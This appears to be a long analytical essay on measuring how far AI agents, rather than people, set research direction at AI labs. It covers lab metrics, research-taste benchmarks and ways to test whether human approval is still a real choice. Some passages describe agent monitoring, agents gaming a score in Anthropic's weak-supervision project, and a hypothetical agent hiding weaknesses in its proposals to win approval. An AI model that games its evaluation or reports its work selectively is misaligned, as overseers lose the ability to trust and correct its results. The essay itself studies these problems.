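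To build the list, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's internal work records, Slack messages, and other documents. It grouped them into 542 entries of varying detail, 378 of which are the most specific kinds of task. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model, acting as judge, assigned the levels.

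Anthropic's ratings describe what happened at one company, which is an improvement on Epoch AI's own ratings, which are three outsiders' opinions about AI systems in general. But the judge is a version of the model whose work it rated. *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of Anthropic's figures, lists validation of the judge by a third party or another company's model as one requirement for an outside check.

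A list that starts from written records will also tend to miss unrecorded decisions, such as the research lead's rejection of six proposals in the invented lab, so it probably contains much more execution than agenda-setting.

The steep rise from under 1 to 26 per cent in six months may partly reflect where the scale divides its levels. A task moves from level 3 to level 4 when Claude goes from doing large chunks of it to doing most of it. Suppose Claude did 45 per cent of the work on many tasks in February and 60 per cent in August. All those tasks would have moved to level 4, and the index would have risen sharply after a moderate change in each.

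The weight of each task matters as much as its rating. If the 378 kinds of task counted equally, 26 per cent would be about 98 of them. For example, repairing failed jobs might account for 300 of the 15,000 sampled tasks, and choosing what goes into the next large training run for only 1. With equal weights, each kind would make up about 0.3 per cent of the total. If tasks were weighted by how often they occur, repairs would make up 2 per cent and the training-run choice less than 0.01 per cent. Under either rule, the index would hardly change if Claude took over that choice.

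### Leading a task and setting a direction

Anthropic's first measurement concerns how much of the work of making new models AI now does in place of people. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, connects this division of work with the question of who makes decisions. He describes a risk that AI will go from collaborating with people to leading, by making more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take.

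Level 4 also covers much more routine work. A model counts as leading a task if it repairs a crashed job after a one-line request, or if it draws up next quarter's research plan after an equally short one. The 26 per cent could consist entirely of tasks like the repair.

In its June essay, Anthropic wrote that Claude could already match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps persisted in its judgement when choosing goals, in engineering as well as research. If that was still true in August, Claude probably led far more execution than agenda-setting. Confirming this would require separate figures for agenda-setting, experiment choice and evaluation of results, not just the overall percentage.

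The zero at level 5 is also weaker evidence than it may seem. It means that people had some part in every kind of task Anthropic measured, but reading a summary and approving the finished work would be enough to keep a task at level 4.

### What people see of the agents' work

Alongside the index, Anthropic published figures on how it oversees its agents. Park reports that about 30,000 of them were active at once on its most-used internal platform, and that monitoring software, which checks each action before the agent carries it out, covered 100 per cent of agents' actions. Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August and found that the software had blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 that month. A second system examines finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look. People review the 50 or so with the highest priority, about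 one in 2,000.

A "decision" in this count seems to be a single step in an agent's work, such as running a command. The monitors are meant to catch dangerous steps, so they should not block an agent that uses a week of computing power on an uninformative experiment, or one that tries forty variants and shows its supervisor only the best. Even if every step is monitored, people may therefore know little about which experiments the agents chose. Researchers would have to learn that from what their agents send back, and how much they learn depends on how carefully they read it.

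Anthropic also measured how it divides computing power, which is part of agenda-setting. In the week of 13 to 20 July, safety research received 6 per cent of the computing power used for AI research and development. Its share of the computing power used for AI-led work was 12 per cent. According to IT之家, Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs much less computing power than training a frontier model, so the share is a poor guide to the company's overall effort.

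A breakdown like this doesn't show who chose the allocation. But the second percentage suggests that Anthropic can already separate AI-led research from other research in its computing records, so it could probably also label each experiment by who proposed it.

### Agent-workdays at OpenAI

OpenAI's most quoted figure is a ratio. In mid-August 2026, its research staff logged 3.14 agent-workdays for every human workday, as Tunguz (2026), in *Is the 3x AI Productivity Gain just a Computer that Never Sleeps?*, reports. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so

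agent-workdays per human workday = (hours that agents ran ÷ 8) ÷ human workdays.

A ratio of 3.14 means that agents ran for about 25 hours for each day a researcher worked. Four agents running in parallel for a little over six hours each would produce that ratio. One agent running nonstop would nearly reach it, because 24 hours make three eight-hour agent-workdays. Tunguz, a venture capitalist, asks whether the apparent threefold gain in productivity is just a machine working around the clock while a person works eight hours.

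*OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the ratio measures running time and doesn't count discoveries, successful experiments or improvements to models. It also doesn't measure who chooses the research direction. Suppose a researcher chooses twenty settings for an experiment and has an agent test them overnight. The agent runs for ten hours, which counts as 1.25 workdays, without choosing anything important. In the morning she asks another agent which problem the team should tackle next, and twenty minutes later she adopts its answer. The second agent chose the team's next problem but added only about 0.04 of a workday to the total.

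The ratio is more informative about oversight. Someone who reads for an hour a day can't follow 25 hours of agents' work in detail, so she has to sample it, rely on summaries, or have another model read it. But even here running time is a rough guide, because an agent may spend most of it waiting for an experiment to finish.

OpenAI's data on long tasks are more relevant to the question because they cover human involvement. OpenAI found that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully had needed human intervention. An intervention might be telling the agent to try another approach, which is experiment choice, or giving it access to a file, which isn't. A record of why people stepped in would distinguish the two. The figure does show that researchers were paying attention during many long tasks, and that the agent made every choice after the initial request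 in the other successful ones.

*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, in a follow-up OpenAI published in November, agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. This figure cannot be compared with the September one to find a trend, because the September figure concerns longer tasks and counts only the successful ones.

The November results also varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks involving inference (running finished models). The result on training runs is more relevant to research direction, because whoever monitors a run is well placed to decide whether to abandon it. However, a person may still make that decision after an agent notices a fault.

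OpenAI's November publication groups its measures into inputs, process and outputs. They include how researchers spend their time and how they view their use of AI, both similar to metrics outside researchers had proposed in March. OpenAI also counted experiments and changed lines of code. The experiment count would be the same whether a person or an agent had thought of the experiments.

In its September snapshot, OpenAI cites its measurements when it says that agents seem to be speeding up research. It then assures readers that people still set its priorities and make the main decisions about its research. This assurance describes how the company works, and neither the 3.14 ratio nor the figures on long tasks can confirm or refute it. OpenAI's account of its automated research intern doesn't help either, because the company defines the intern as a system that works "under human direction",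 so a system that chose its own research problems wouldn't qualify.

### Why tokens are a poor measure of direction

In the September snapshot, OpenAI also sorted its agents' tokens by the kinds of work in Epoch AI's catalogue. Tokens are the short pieces of text, often a word or part of a word, that a model reads and writes. High-level planning accounted for a minimal fraction of the agents' tokens, but this does not establish that agents do little planning or that people do it instead.

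Decisions take very little text, so token use can fail to show who makes them. In the invented lab, somebody might write, "Stop variant B and give its 500 processors to variant C for two weeks." That message uses about 20 tokens and commits 168,000 processor-hours. Writing and debugging the code for variant C might take an agent 200,000 tokens. Planning would account for 0.01 per cent of the agent's tokens if it also made the decision and none if a person did, a difference too small to see on a chart.

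Sorting work into categories adds to the problem. An agent halfway through a long coding job may decide which experiment to run next in a single line, and a system that assigns the whole job to one category would label that line as coding. Sorting can also overstate the agent's role. If a researcher talks a plan over with an agent for two hours, rejects all its suggestions and goes ahead with her own idea, she will have generated many planning tokens but made the whole decision herself.

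So one would expect a minimal share for planning whether people or agents do most of the directing. A change in that share would be more informative. If planning's share of tokens rose from 1 to 5 per cent over a year, people would at least be consulting agents about plans more often, and it would be worth finding out how often they followed the advice.

Spending on agents has the same weakness, since it mostly reflects the number of tokens, but how it is divided among researchers is still useful to know. Udinmwen reports that some researchers' agents cost as much as $23,000 a day. A researcher with that budget can explore far more ideas than a colleague with a tenth of it, whether people or agents come up with them. If a few researchers account for most of the spending, they may have most of the influence over what a lab tries.

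Shares of code call for even more caution, because they are evidence about execution and have little bearing on who chooses the direction. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. One writer on the Redwood Research blog guessed in 2025 that engineers would become less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 per cent of the code, since AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code with little value. One Anthropic employee had gone about five months without writing any code, but somebody in that position may be specifying every experiment in detail or accepting whatever comes back.

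### Counting decisions in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) is the only one of these publications that counts decisions. It analyses about 400,000 sessions in which some 235,000 people used Claude Code between October 2025 and April 2026. In each round of a session, the person types a request or reply, and Claude then carries out a series of actions, such as reading files and running commands. A typical session has about four rounds.

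An AI model read each session and listed the meaningful decisions in it. It sorted them into planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) and execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write, which language and commands to use), then credited each one to the person or to Claude. In the average session, people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions and 20 per cent of the execution decisions.

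The study's main strength is that it separates planning decisions from execution decisions. In a session with 10 planning decisions and 40 execution decisions, divided at the average rates, the person would make 7 of the planning decisions and 8 of the execution decisions, or 15 of the 50. It would be true both that Claude made 70 per cent of all the decisions and that the person made 70 per cent of the planning decisions.

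The planning category is broad. Deciding what to do resembles agenda-setting, deciding which approach to take resembles experiment choice, and deciding what counts as done is part of evaluating results. Suppose 4 of the 10 planning decisions are about what to do, 4 are about the approach and 2 are about what counts as done. If Claude makes 3 of the decisions about the approach and the person makes all the others, the person's share is 70 per cent, even though Claude chose most of the approaches. Many other divisions would produce the same average.

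Crediting each decision to one side also hides what role the person played. The person might think of an approach unprompted, choose from three that Claude proposes by typing "the second one", or approve Claude's only proposal by typing "fine". The study has only two categories for these three cases.

Anthropic also counted the actions Claude took after each request. Claude took about 8 actions when the person made more than 80 per cent of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80 per cent of the planning decisions. This suggests that the longer an agent works without checking in, the less the person is directing it.

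The study's data on expertise don't fit the rule. A model used each transcript to rate how well the person seemed to understand the task. Requests from novices led to about 5 actions each, and requests from experts led to about 12. An expert can say exactly what she wants, so the agent can do more before it needs her again. Long stretches of unsupervised work can therefore result from very precise direction or from hardly any. If a lab reported only how long its agents run, outsiders couldn't tell which it was.

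People with more expertise also got better results. By the strictest measure, which requires hard evidence such as passing tests, novices' sessions succeeded 15 per cent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for people rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code in 19 per cent of cases, compared with 5 to 7 per cent for everyone else. Anthropic compared sessions involving the same kind of work, of similar value, in the same month, which rules out some other explanations. The person's contribution therefore seems to have mattered, though deep mastery added little beyond a working grasp of the subject.

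These figures can't substitute for a measurement of AI research, because the study covers Claude Code users in general. Programmers are the largest group, but the users also include managers, lawyers, salespeople and scientists, and a typical task is to build or repair software. AI researchers may have stronger views than most users about what to try next, which would raise the human share of planning, but they may also give their agents longer and more open-ended problems, which would lower it.

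The study also covers only interactive sessions. Anthropic acknowledges that this leaves out a substantial share of use, in which no person takes part once the agent has started. This includes agents that run overnight or take instructions from another agent. In these sessions, a person makes decisions only in the opening request, if a person wrote it. Excluding these sessions probably makes people's share of planning look larger than it is across all use of the tool.

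These figures depend on how a model classifies each transcript. Anthropic reports that its classifiers agreed with a stronger reference model on the majority of sessions. That is good enough to support a difference as large as that between 70 and 20 per cent, but it would be less reliable for detecting a fall from 70 to 65 per cent.

### What other companies would have to publish

Even the two September snapshots can't be compared, because Anthropic's 26 per cent is a share of research and development work and OpenAI's 3.14 is a ratio of running times. If both companies' agents did exactly the same things, Anthropic could still raise its percentage by rating a task more generously, and OpenAI could still raise its ratio by leaving agents running for longer.

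OpenAI and Anthropic now publish one matching series, their records of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model can compress text after the first stage of its training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released OpenAI's record in November, and Kaplan published Anthropic's on 4 December. This shows that rival labs can report the same quantity when they choose to. But pretraining loss measures capability, and a model designed entirely by people could have the same loss as one designed mostly by agents.

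The September figures are more systematic than the "patchy, voluntary releases" that CSET described in January, but each covers only one company and uses that company's own method. To learn whether people choose the direction of research across the industry, one would need figures based on the same list of tasks, weighting rules and definition of a decision from Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI and the leading Chinese labs. Anthropic's 26 per cent may not hold for any of them. A lab with fewer researchers and less computing power might give its agents more freedom in order to save staff time, or less in order to avoid wasting computing power.

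Some of the most useful numbers a lab could report are simple, such as the acceptance rate for its agents' research proposals and a count of who first suggested the experiments that received the most computing power. The 26 per cent, the 3.14 and the code shares measure neither. Anthropic could approximate the second by applying the June study's method to its own researchers' sessions and counting agenda-setting, experiment choice and evaluation separately. It would have to extend the method to agents that work without a person in the session, which it already calls a priority for future work.

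## Can models already choose what to research?

Once a model chooses research directions better than people do, its lab has a strong motive to let it. Chan and colleagues therefore treat tests of ability as leading indicators of automation, although tests of a model's research judgement don't show who chooses the direction now. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. One of them, a professor, predicted that "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means" once AI can run whole research cycles and people become the bottleneck.

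*TastyBench*, a post on the forum LessWrong, separates strategic taste, the judgement used to choose a problem, from tactical taste, the judgement used to choose how to work on it. Setting a research agenda needs strategic taste, and choosing experiments needs tactical taste. Tactical taste is much easier to test, because an evaluator can fix the problem in advance and measure how much progress the model makes on it.

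### Picking the next step

Anthropic compared its models' choices of experiments with those of its own researchers. It looked at Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers were investigating an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. It found 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour, showed various models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had proposed the better step.

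Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher in 51 per cent of the 129 moments, or about 66. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview beat the researcher in 64 per cent, or about 83.

Anthropic chose these moments because the researcher's decision had room for improvement, which favoured the models, and it says that the test isn't a like-for-like comparison. It also ran the test on 127 moments where the researcher's next move had been strong, and found that the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time.

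The two sets of moments allow a rough estimate of how a model would do over a whole working day. Suppose a share *d* of a researcher's decisions are detours and the rest are strong moves. The model's overall win rate would be

64*d* + 20(1 − *d*) per cent.

If one decision in five were a detour, the model would win 29 per cent of the time. It would win half the time only if about two decisions in three were detours. The estimate may underrate the model, since a suggestion much like the researcher's own good move would rarely count as better. Still, it shows that the researcher could choose better overall even though the model wins 64 per cent of the time on chosen moments. Researchers also don't know when they are about to take a detour, so they can't simply hand over the decisions they would get wrong.

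The comparison also favoured the models because the judge could see the problems the researcher's step had caused, but not any that the model's step would have caused, since nobody carried it out. The judge was also a Claude model assessing other Claude models, although the 20 per cent result shows that it didn't prefer them automatically. These biases probably affected all the models in much the same way, so the rise from 51 to 64 per cent is better evidence than either figure alone. Anthropic mainly uses the test to compare its models over time.

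### Choosing experiments on a fixed problem

Testing whether a model chooses good experiments requires running them. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) did this in *TasteVal* for eight research problems, including how to select training data and how to train a language model. The model under test describes an experiment in words. A second model, the same one in every trial, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. The first model then decides what to try next. This separates skill at choosing experiments from skill at programming.

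Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, many from leading AI companies and universities, to do the same job with the same coding model. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the standard. People and models alike had 40 hours on a single processor. The main measure is

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needed to reach a score ÷ computing time the model needed to reach it.

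Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, meaning it could reach in about 17 hours a score that took the best expert 40 hours. The margin of error is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but even at the low end the model would be faster than the expert. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months.

Opus 5.5 chose experiments better than the experts did, at least on problems that fit on one processor and have a clear score. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a run with an expert. At those prices, a lab might let a model choose experiments even if it chose slightly worse than the lab's researchers.

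On four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn also hid how they scored the work, so the model had to devise its own measure of progress. The multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four problems are too few to measure the drop precisely, and the experts used for comparison could see their scores. But real research rarely comes with a ready-made score, so the main result probably overstates how well models would choose experiments inside a lab.

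Models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from luck, which is part of evaluating results. Training the same model twice gives slightly different scores. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human runs began by measuring this variation and later ignored any single improvement smaller than it. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to see whether an improvement was real. A lab that let such a model decide what to build on would sometimes build on results that were due to chance.

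None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component that was new to the literature. Most used known methods with new settings or combined them in new ways. The human experts' submissions contained no new components either, so this result doesn't show that humans are more original. Forty hours on one processor may not be enough for anyone to invent something that beats a good combination of known methods.

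### Predicting which ideas will work

The research lead in the invented lab kept three of nine proposals before anyone had run an experiment on them. To choose well, she had to predict which ideas would work. Researchers have tested models on this skill since at least 2025. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen, Si and colleagues asked models which of two competing ideas from conference papers had done better on benchmarks.

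"Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models" tested whether a model could predict which of two research ideas would perform better on benchmarks. On 45 pairs of ideas about language models, a version of GPT-4.1 trained on past results and connected to a paper search was right 64.4 per cent of the time. The majority vote of five experts was right 48.9 per cent of the time, slightly below chance and seven pairs fewer than the system. Taking only the best expert on each topic raised the human figure to 60 per cent. On the full set of 1,585 pairs, the system was right 77 per cent of the time, while models without this training did no better than guessing.

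The experts' result may matter more for research direction, because if experienced people can't tell which of two ideas will work, a model doesn't need much judgement to compete with them. However, the experts spent about nine minutes on each pair, while a research lead may think about a proposal for weeks and discuss it with colleagues.

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan showed in May 2026 that even a small model can learn to pick the better of two research ideas (*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*). They collected 11,488 pairs of ideas with known results and used most of them to train a model with 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a single processor. On the remaining pairs, it picked the better idea 77.1 per cent of the time, compared with 61.1 per cent for GPT-5, which had no special training for the task.

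By October, leading models could make useful predictions without such training. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had models propose 288 changes to programs for eight machine learning competitions. The researchers ran each change and asked five models to predict its effect. Opus 5.5 was right 82 per cent of the time about whether a change would help or hurt. Its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in outcomes (*R*² = 0.49), but it underestimated the large effects. Bansal and colleagues didn't test people, so their results don't show whether a researcher would have predicted better.

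They do show what such predictions are worth to a lab that can afford to run only one idea from a long list. Under a simple statistical model,

average gain from the model's top choice = √*R*² × gain from the best idea on the list,

with both gains measured from the average idea. For Opus 5.5, √0.49 is 0.7. If the best idea would raise a score by 10 points more than the average one, the model's top choice would raise it by about 7 points more. That is good enough for drawing up a shortlist, and Bansal and colleagues conclude that predictions can help set priorities but can't replace experiments.

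All these studies compare ideas that aim to improve the same score. But the lead's nine proposals might address nine different faults in the lab's agents. Even if a model predicted that note-keeping would cut forgotten instructions by a third and another proposal would halve crashes, the lead would still have to decide which fault matters more.

### What people decided in the weak-supervision project

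In the Anthropic project on weak supervisors, agents did more than choose single experiments. They ran a whole investigation. The problem stands in for one that people may face in future, which is how to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A small model, the teacher, labels examples, and a larger model, the student, learns from these imperfect labels. The aim is to get the student as close as possible to the performance it would have reached by learning from correct answers:

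performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (score after training on correct answers − teacher's score).

Suppose the teacher scores 60 and a student trained on correct answers scores 80. A student that scores 64.6 has recovered 23 per cent of the gap, and one that scores 79.4 has recovered 97 per cent.

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two researchers recovered 23 per cent after spending seven days on four methods from earlier work, and nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97 per cent in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. But the agents worked for 800 hours in total, whereas two people working eight hours a day for a week would put in 112. The researchers were also tuning existing methods, while the agents could devise their own and check their score as often as they liked.

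People chose the problem, the data, the two models and the measure of success before the agents began. Anthropic deliberately picked a problem "unusually well-suited to automation", because a single number shows whether a method works, which isn't true of most problems in AI safety.

People also gave each agent a different, intentionally vague starting point, such as reweighting the training data. Without these, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and recovered a little under 70 per cent of the gap. A few lines of human direction seem to have added almost 30 percentage points, although chance could explain some of the difference because only two teams of agents were compared. But requiring agents to follow a fixed sequence of steps made their results worse, because agents that planned their own work ran small tests before committing to larger ones. A lab would get the best results from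 this system by suggesting starting points and letting the agents plan the experiments.

People still had to evaluate the results, partly because the agents cheated. In a trial on maths problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. Others trained with many random starting points and kept the luckiest run, or worked out the correct labels by changing one answer at a time and watching how the score changed. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they had not predicted any of these tricks. Anthropic found and disqualified the entries that used them. An agent that judges its success by its score can't be relied on to notice when the score stops measuring what people care about.

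People then had to find out whether the surviving methods worked elsewhere. The best one recovered 94 per cent of the gap on maths problems and 47 per cent on coding problems. But when the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using the systems that train Anthropic's commercial models, the score improved by only half a point, which could have been chance. They tested only one idea at that scale, and they suspect their set-up was partly responsible. A lab relying on the 97 per cent alone might still have used the method in an expensive training run without any benefit. People still decided whether to scale up a method or drop it.

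Anthropic also concludes from the project that a large volume of ideas might make up for a lack of taste. Agents that can run hundreds of quick experiments may find a good method without predicting which one it will be. If so, a lab could let models choose experiments before they have good judgement. This would work best for experiments on small models, which take an hour or two to train in this project. A lab that can do only a few very large training runs a year can't try everything, so it still needs somebody who chooses those runs well.

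### Choosing the problem

The AI Scientist, an automated research system built by Lu, Clune and colleagues, also picks its own topics, but within a branch of machine learning that people choose. It builds up a list of research directions, explains why each would be interesting, and discards those too close to published work. For its test at a conference workshop in 2025, people gave it only the workshop's broad theme, the limitations of deep learning. They then picked the most promising outputs at each stage and submitted three papers.

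Only one of the three papers passed peer review, and it reported a negative result. The system's developers thought that none of them was good enough for the main conference, and listed "naive or underdeveloped ideas" among the system's common failings. Lu and colleagues point out that the human filtering only saved money, because without it the system would have produced the same three papers along with others. But somebody would still have had to pick out those three. The test therefore shows that the system can generate topics, but people decided which of them deserved a paper. It also used models that are now well out of date.

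In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested choice of topic on a much larger scale. They gave six models the literature in four areas of AI up to the end of 2025 and had them write more than 90,000 proposals. They then compared these with papers that human researchers published between January and August 2026. The models' proposals resembled the human papers only 18 per cent as much as those papers resembled one another. The proposals overlapped with the papers far more often on the problem than on the method.

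A low match could mean that a model found good ideas people had missed, rather than that it had poor judgement. To check this, Zhong and colleagues had eleven reviewers rate 192 documents, half proposals and half human papers, without knowing which were which. The reviewers gave the proposals 39 points out of 100 overall and the papers 49. They thought the proposals with no human counterpart were the least likely to succeed, so most of these were probably not missed opportunities.

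Matching human choices is a doubtful measure of taste, however. Of the six models, Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas but got the lowest ratings from the reviewers. The six were also mostly small or freely available, and did not include the strongest models of late 2026.

*IdeaTaste* seems to contradict *TasteVal*, because Zhong and colleagues conclude that models are worse at choosing a method than at choosing a problem. Apart from the difference in models, the most likely explanation is that models in *IdeaTaste* had to write a complete proposal without running anything, while those in *TasteVal* could try something, see the result and change course. Human papers also resemble one another more in their problems than in their methods, so the problem is easier to match.

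Another way to test strategic taste is to check whether a model prefers the same proposals as experienced researchers. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) did this with 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, agreed with the researchers 60 per cent of the time, while Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would have agreed 77 per cent of the time. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so even the best model may have been close to guessing.

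This test scores models against researchers' opinions of the proposals rather than the results of the research, so a model with better judgement than the researchers would lose marks when it disagreed with them. A commenter on *TASTE* also objected that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that the model had reasoned only briefly and couldn't search the web. Perhaps neither the researchers nor the model gave a considered opinion.

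Models may also choose different research directions than people would. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) describes a test in which eight models chose how to follow up a piece of existing research. The models repeatedly chose directions other than those the original researchers had recommended, and often made the same choice when the options were reordered. Their choices may be better or worse than the researchers', but a lab that let a model set its agenda could change what it studies as well as how fast it works.

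### Will models learn to choose goals?

In June 2026 Anthropic still listed research taste among the areas where people had the advantage. This includes choosing which problems matter, knowing which results to trust, and recognising when an approach is a dead end. Anthropic said it was "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods could give models that ability, but suggested that taste might be another skill that AI systems lack for a time and then acquire, as they did with explaining why a joke is funny.

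The researchers Field and colleagues interviewed were similarly divided. Fifteen of the 25 distinguished coming up with research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected the first to be harder to automate. Those at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers know more about the newest models, but they also have more incentive to believe in them. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so the split may not hold across the field.

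The divide had exceptions. One professor described much of AI research as a "humongous search" through possible settings and saw no obstacle to automating the work of a doctoral student. In this view, research judgement mostly consists of trying many options and learning from the results, and models should get better at it as they have at programming.

A doctoral student argued the opposite. Nobody can tell in advance which idea will change a field, the student said, so it is very hard to evaluate such ideas or train a model to produce them. Models also tend to learn what is typical in their data, while the most valuable ideas are exceptions. The argument is strongest for rare breakthroughs. Anthropic replies that breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart and that most progress consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and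 fixing it. That is a good reply about the pace of progress but a less convincing one about who directs research, because even a lab that makes only small improvements has to decide what to scale up and which fault to fix first.

Two participants thought that generating ideas is easy and that the difficulty is telling good ones from bad. A researcher at a leading company said the threshold to watch for is whether a model can rank its own answers, and expected human time to stop limiting progress once it can. Models have since moved some way towards that threshold. Bansal and colleagues found that the best models could rank ideas for machine learning experiments fairly well and showed no sign of favouring their own.

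The 2026 results therefore support the optimists on experiment choice, at least where a score is available, but much less on agenda-setting. The difference probably comes from how models learn. An experiment on a small model produces a result within hours, and a lab can collect thousands of results to train on. A decision to spend a year on one problem can be judged only much later, if at all, and nobody finds out what the other problems would have yielded. Human opinion is a poor substitute for results because people disagree so much. In Baig and colleagues' study, the researchers' estimated rate of agreement before they discussed the proposals with one another was 53 per cent, barely better than chance.

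That obstacle may not last. Jaffe and Sherburn note that labs may not yet be training models specifically to choose experiments well, in which case the rapid improvement so far came from models becoming more capable in general. Judgement about problems could improve in the same way, without many verdicts to learn from. There are few tests of that judgement, and they mostly leave out the strongest models, so a marked improvement might go unnoticed for some time.

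Part of setting a research agenda is a matter of preference, not skill. Suppose a lab has to choose between making its next model faster and making it safer. Even if a model could perfectly predict the results of both projects, the lab would still have to decide which result it wanted. People who disagree about that would grade the same choice differently, so no benchmark could show that the model had chosen better than they would.

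## When does human approval stop being a human choice?

A lab can easily count sign-offs. If its rules require a person to approve every large training run, its records will contain a name and date for each one, whether that person spent a week weighing alternatives or clicked a button between meetings. The lab could therefore truthfully say that people approve all its major decisions, even if nobody there had rejected a model's proposal for months.

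### How much of the choice is left

Information theory offers one way to measure how much of a choice the approver still makes. Its unit is the bit, and halving the number of options takes one bit of selection. As an invented example, suppose an agent in the note-keeping project could run any of 1,024 experiments, and that each starts out equally likely to be the one the lab runs. The agent narrows the list to 8 and ranks them, and the research lead picks one:

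selection by the model = log₂(1,024 ÷ 8) = 7 bits

selection by the person = log₂(8 ÷ 1) = 3 bits.

The lead made the final decision, but the model did 70 per cent of the selecting.

Her choice adds the full 3 bits only if she is equally likely to pick any of the eight. If she always takes the model's top recommendation, she adds 0 bits, because anyone who has seen the ranking can predict her pick, and the lab would run the same experiments without her. If she takes the top recommendation nine times in ten and otherwise picks evenly among the other seven, she adds about 0.75 bits. Approving or rejecting a single proposal adds at most 1 bit, and only 0.29 bits if she approves 95 per cent of the time.

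Bits measure how far somebody narrowed the options, regardless of how well they chose, so a lead who picked among the eight experiments by rolling a die would still supply all 3 bits. The calculation also ignores how much the options differ. If the eight experiments are small variations on one idea, her pick hardly matters, but if they test eight different explanations of why agents forget, it could matter more than everything the model discarded. And if she told the model what to look for, some of its 7 bits should be credited to her.

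A lead may also still be using her judgment when the score is 0. She might study all eight experiments every time, agree with the model every time, and still be ready to stop a bad one, even though her approval has made no difference so far.

### Why a high acceptance rate is ambiguous

Suppose a research lead has approved 96 of an agent's last 100 proposals. The agent may have learned what she wants, so it carries out her research direction and needs little correction. Or she may have stopped judging the proposals, which leaves the agent to set the direction. If the lab trains the agent on her approvals, it could also learn to write proposals she will approve, perhaps by leaving out their weaknesses.

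One of these situations can turn into another while the approval rate stays the same. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed twelve regular users of AI about times when they had accepted its work without much checking. One described examining the system's output at first and then stopping: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Similarly, the lead might approve 96 of 100 proposals in March after reading them all and disliking four, and 96 of 100 in September after skimming them and noticing obvious mistakes in four.

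Relying on a good system can also be sensible most of the time. Skitka's NASA report, *Automation*, describes an experiment in which 80 students performed simulated flight tasks, some with a computer aid that told them when to act and what to do. The aid was right about 94 per cent of the time. Students with it responded correctly to 89 of 100 events on average, compared with 84 for those without.

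But the students with the aid did badly when it was wrong. On six occasions it gave an instruction that their gauges or map contradicted. They followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions, although they knew that the aid could be wrong and that the other instruments were always accurate. Nearly a quarter followed all six. They also missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, while students without an aid missed 0.18 of the same six. Psychologists call this tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking "automation bias". A lab whose staff approved almost everything might likewise get better research on average and still miss its model's worst proposals.

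### Testing whether people are still judging

A lab can separate agreement from habit by asking the lead to choose before she sees the model's recommendation. For a random sample of decisions, the lab would give the lead the eight experiments in no particular order, record her pick, then show her the model's ranking and let her change her mind.

Suppose a researcher choosing among eight experiments picks the model's favourite 45 per cent of the time without seeing its ranking, and 95 per cent of the time when she sees the ranking first. Guessing would match the model 12.5 per cent of the time, so she and the model share some judgement. Seeing the ranking adds the other 50 percentage points. If she picked the model's favourite 90 per cent of the time without seeing the ranking, her high acceptance rate would mostly reflect real agreement. The test can't show whether she or the model is right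 when they differ. The lab could learn that only by running both experiments.

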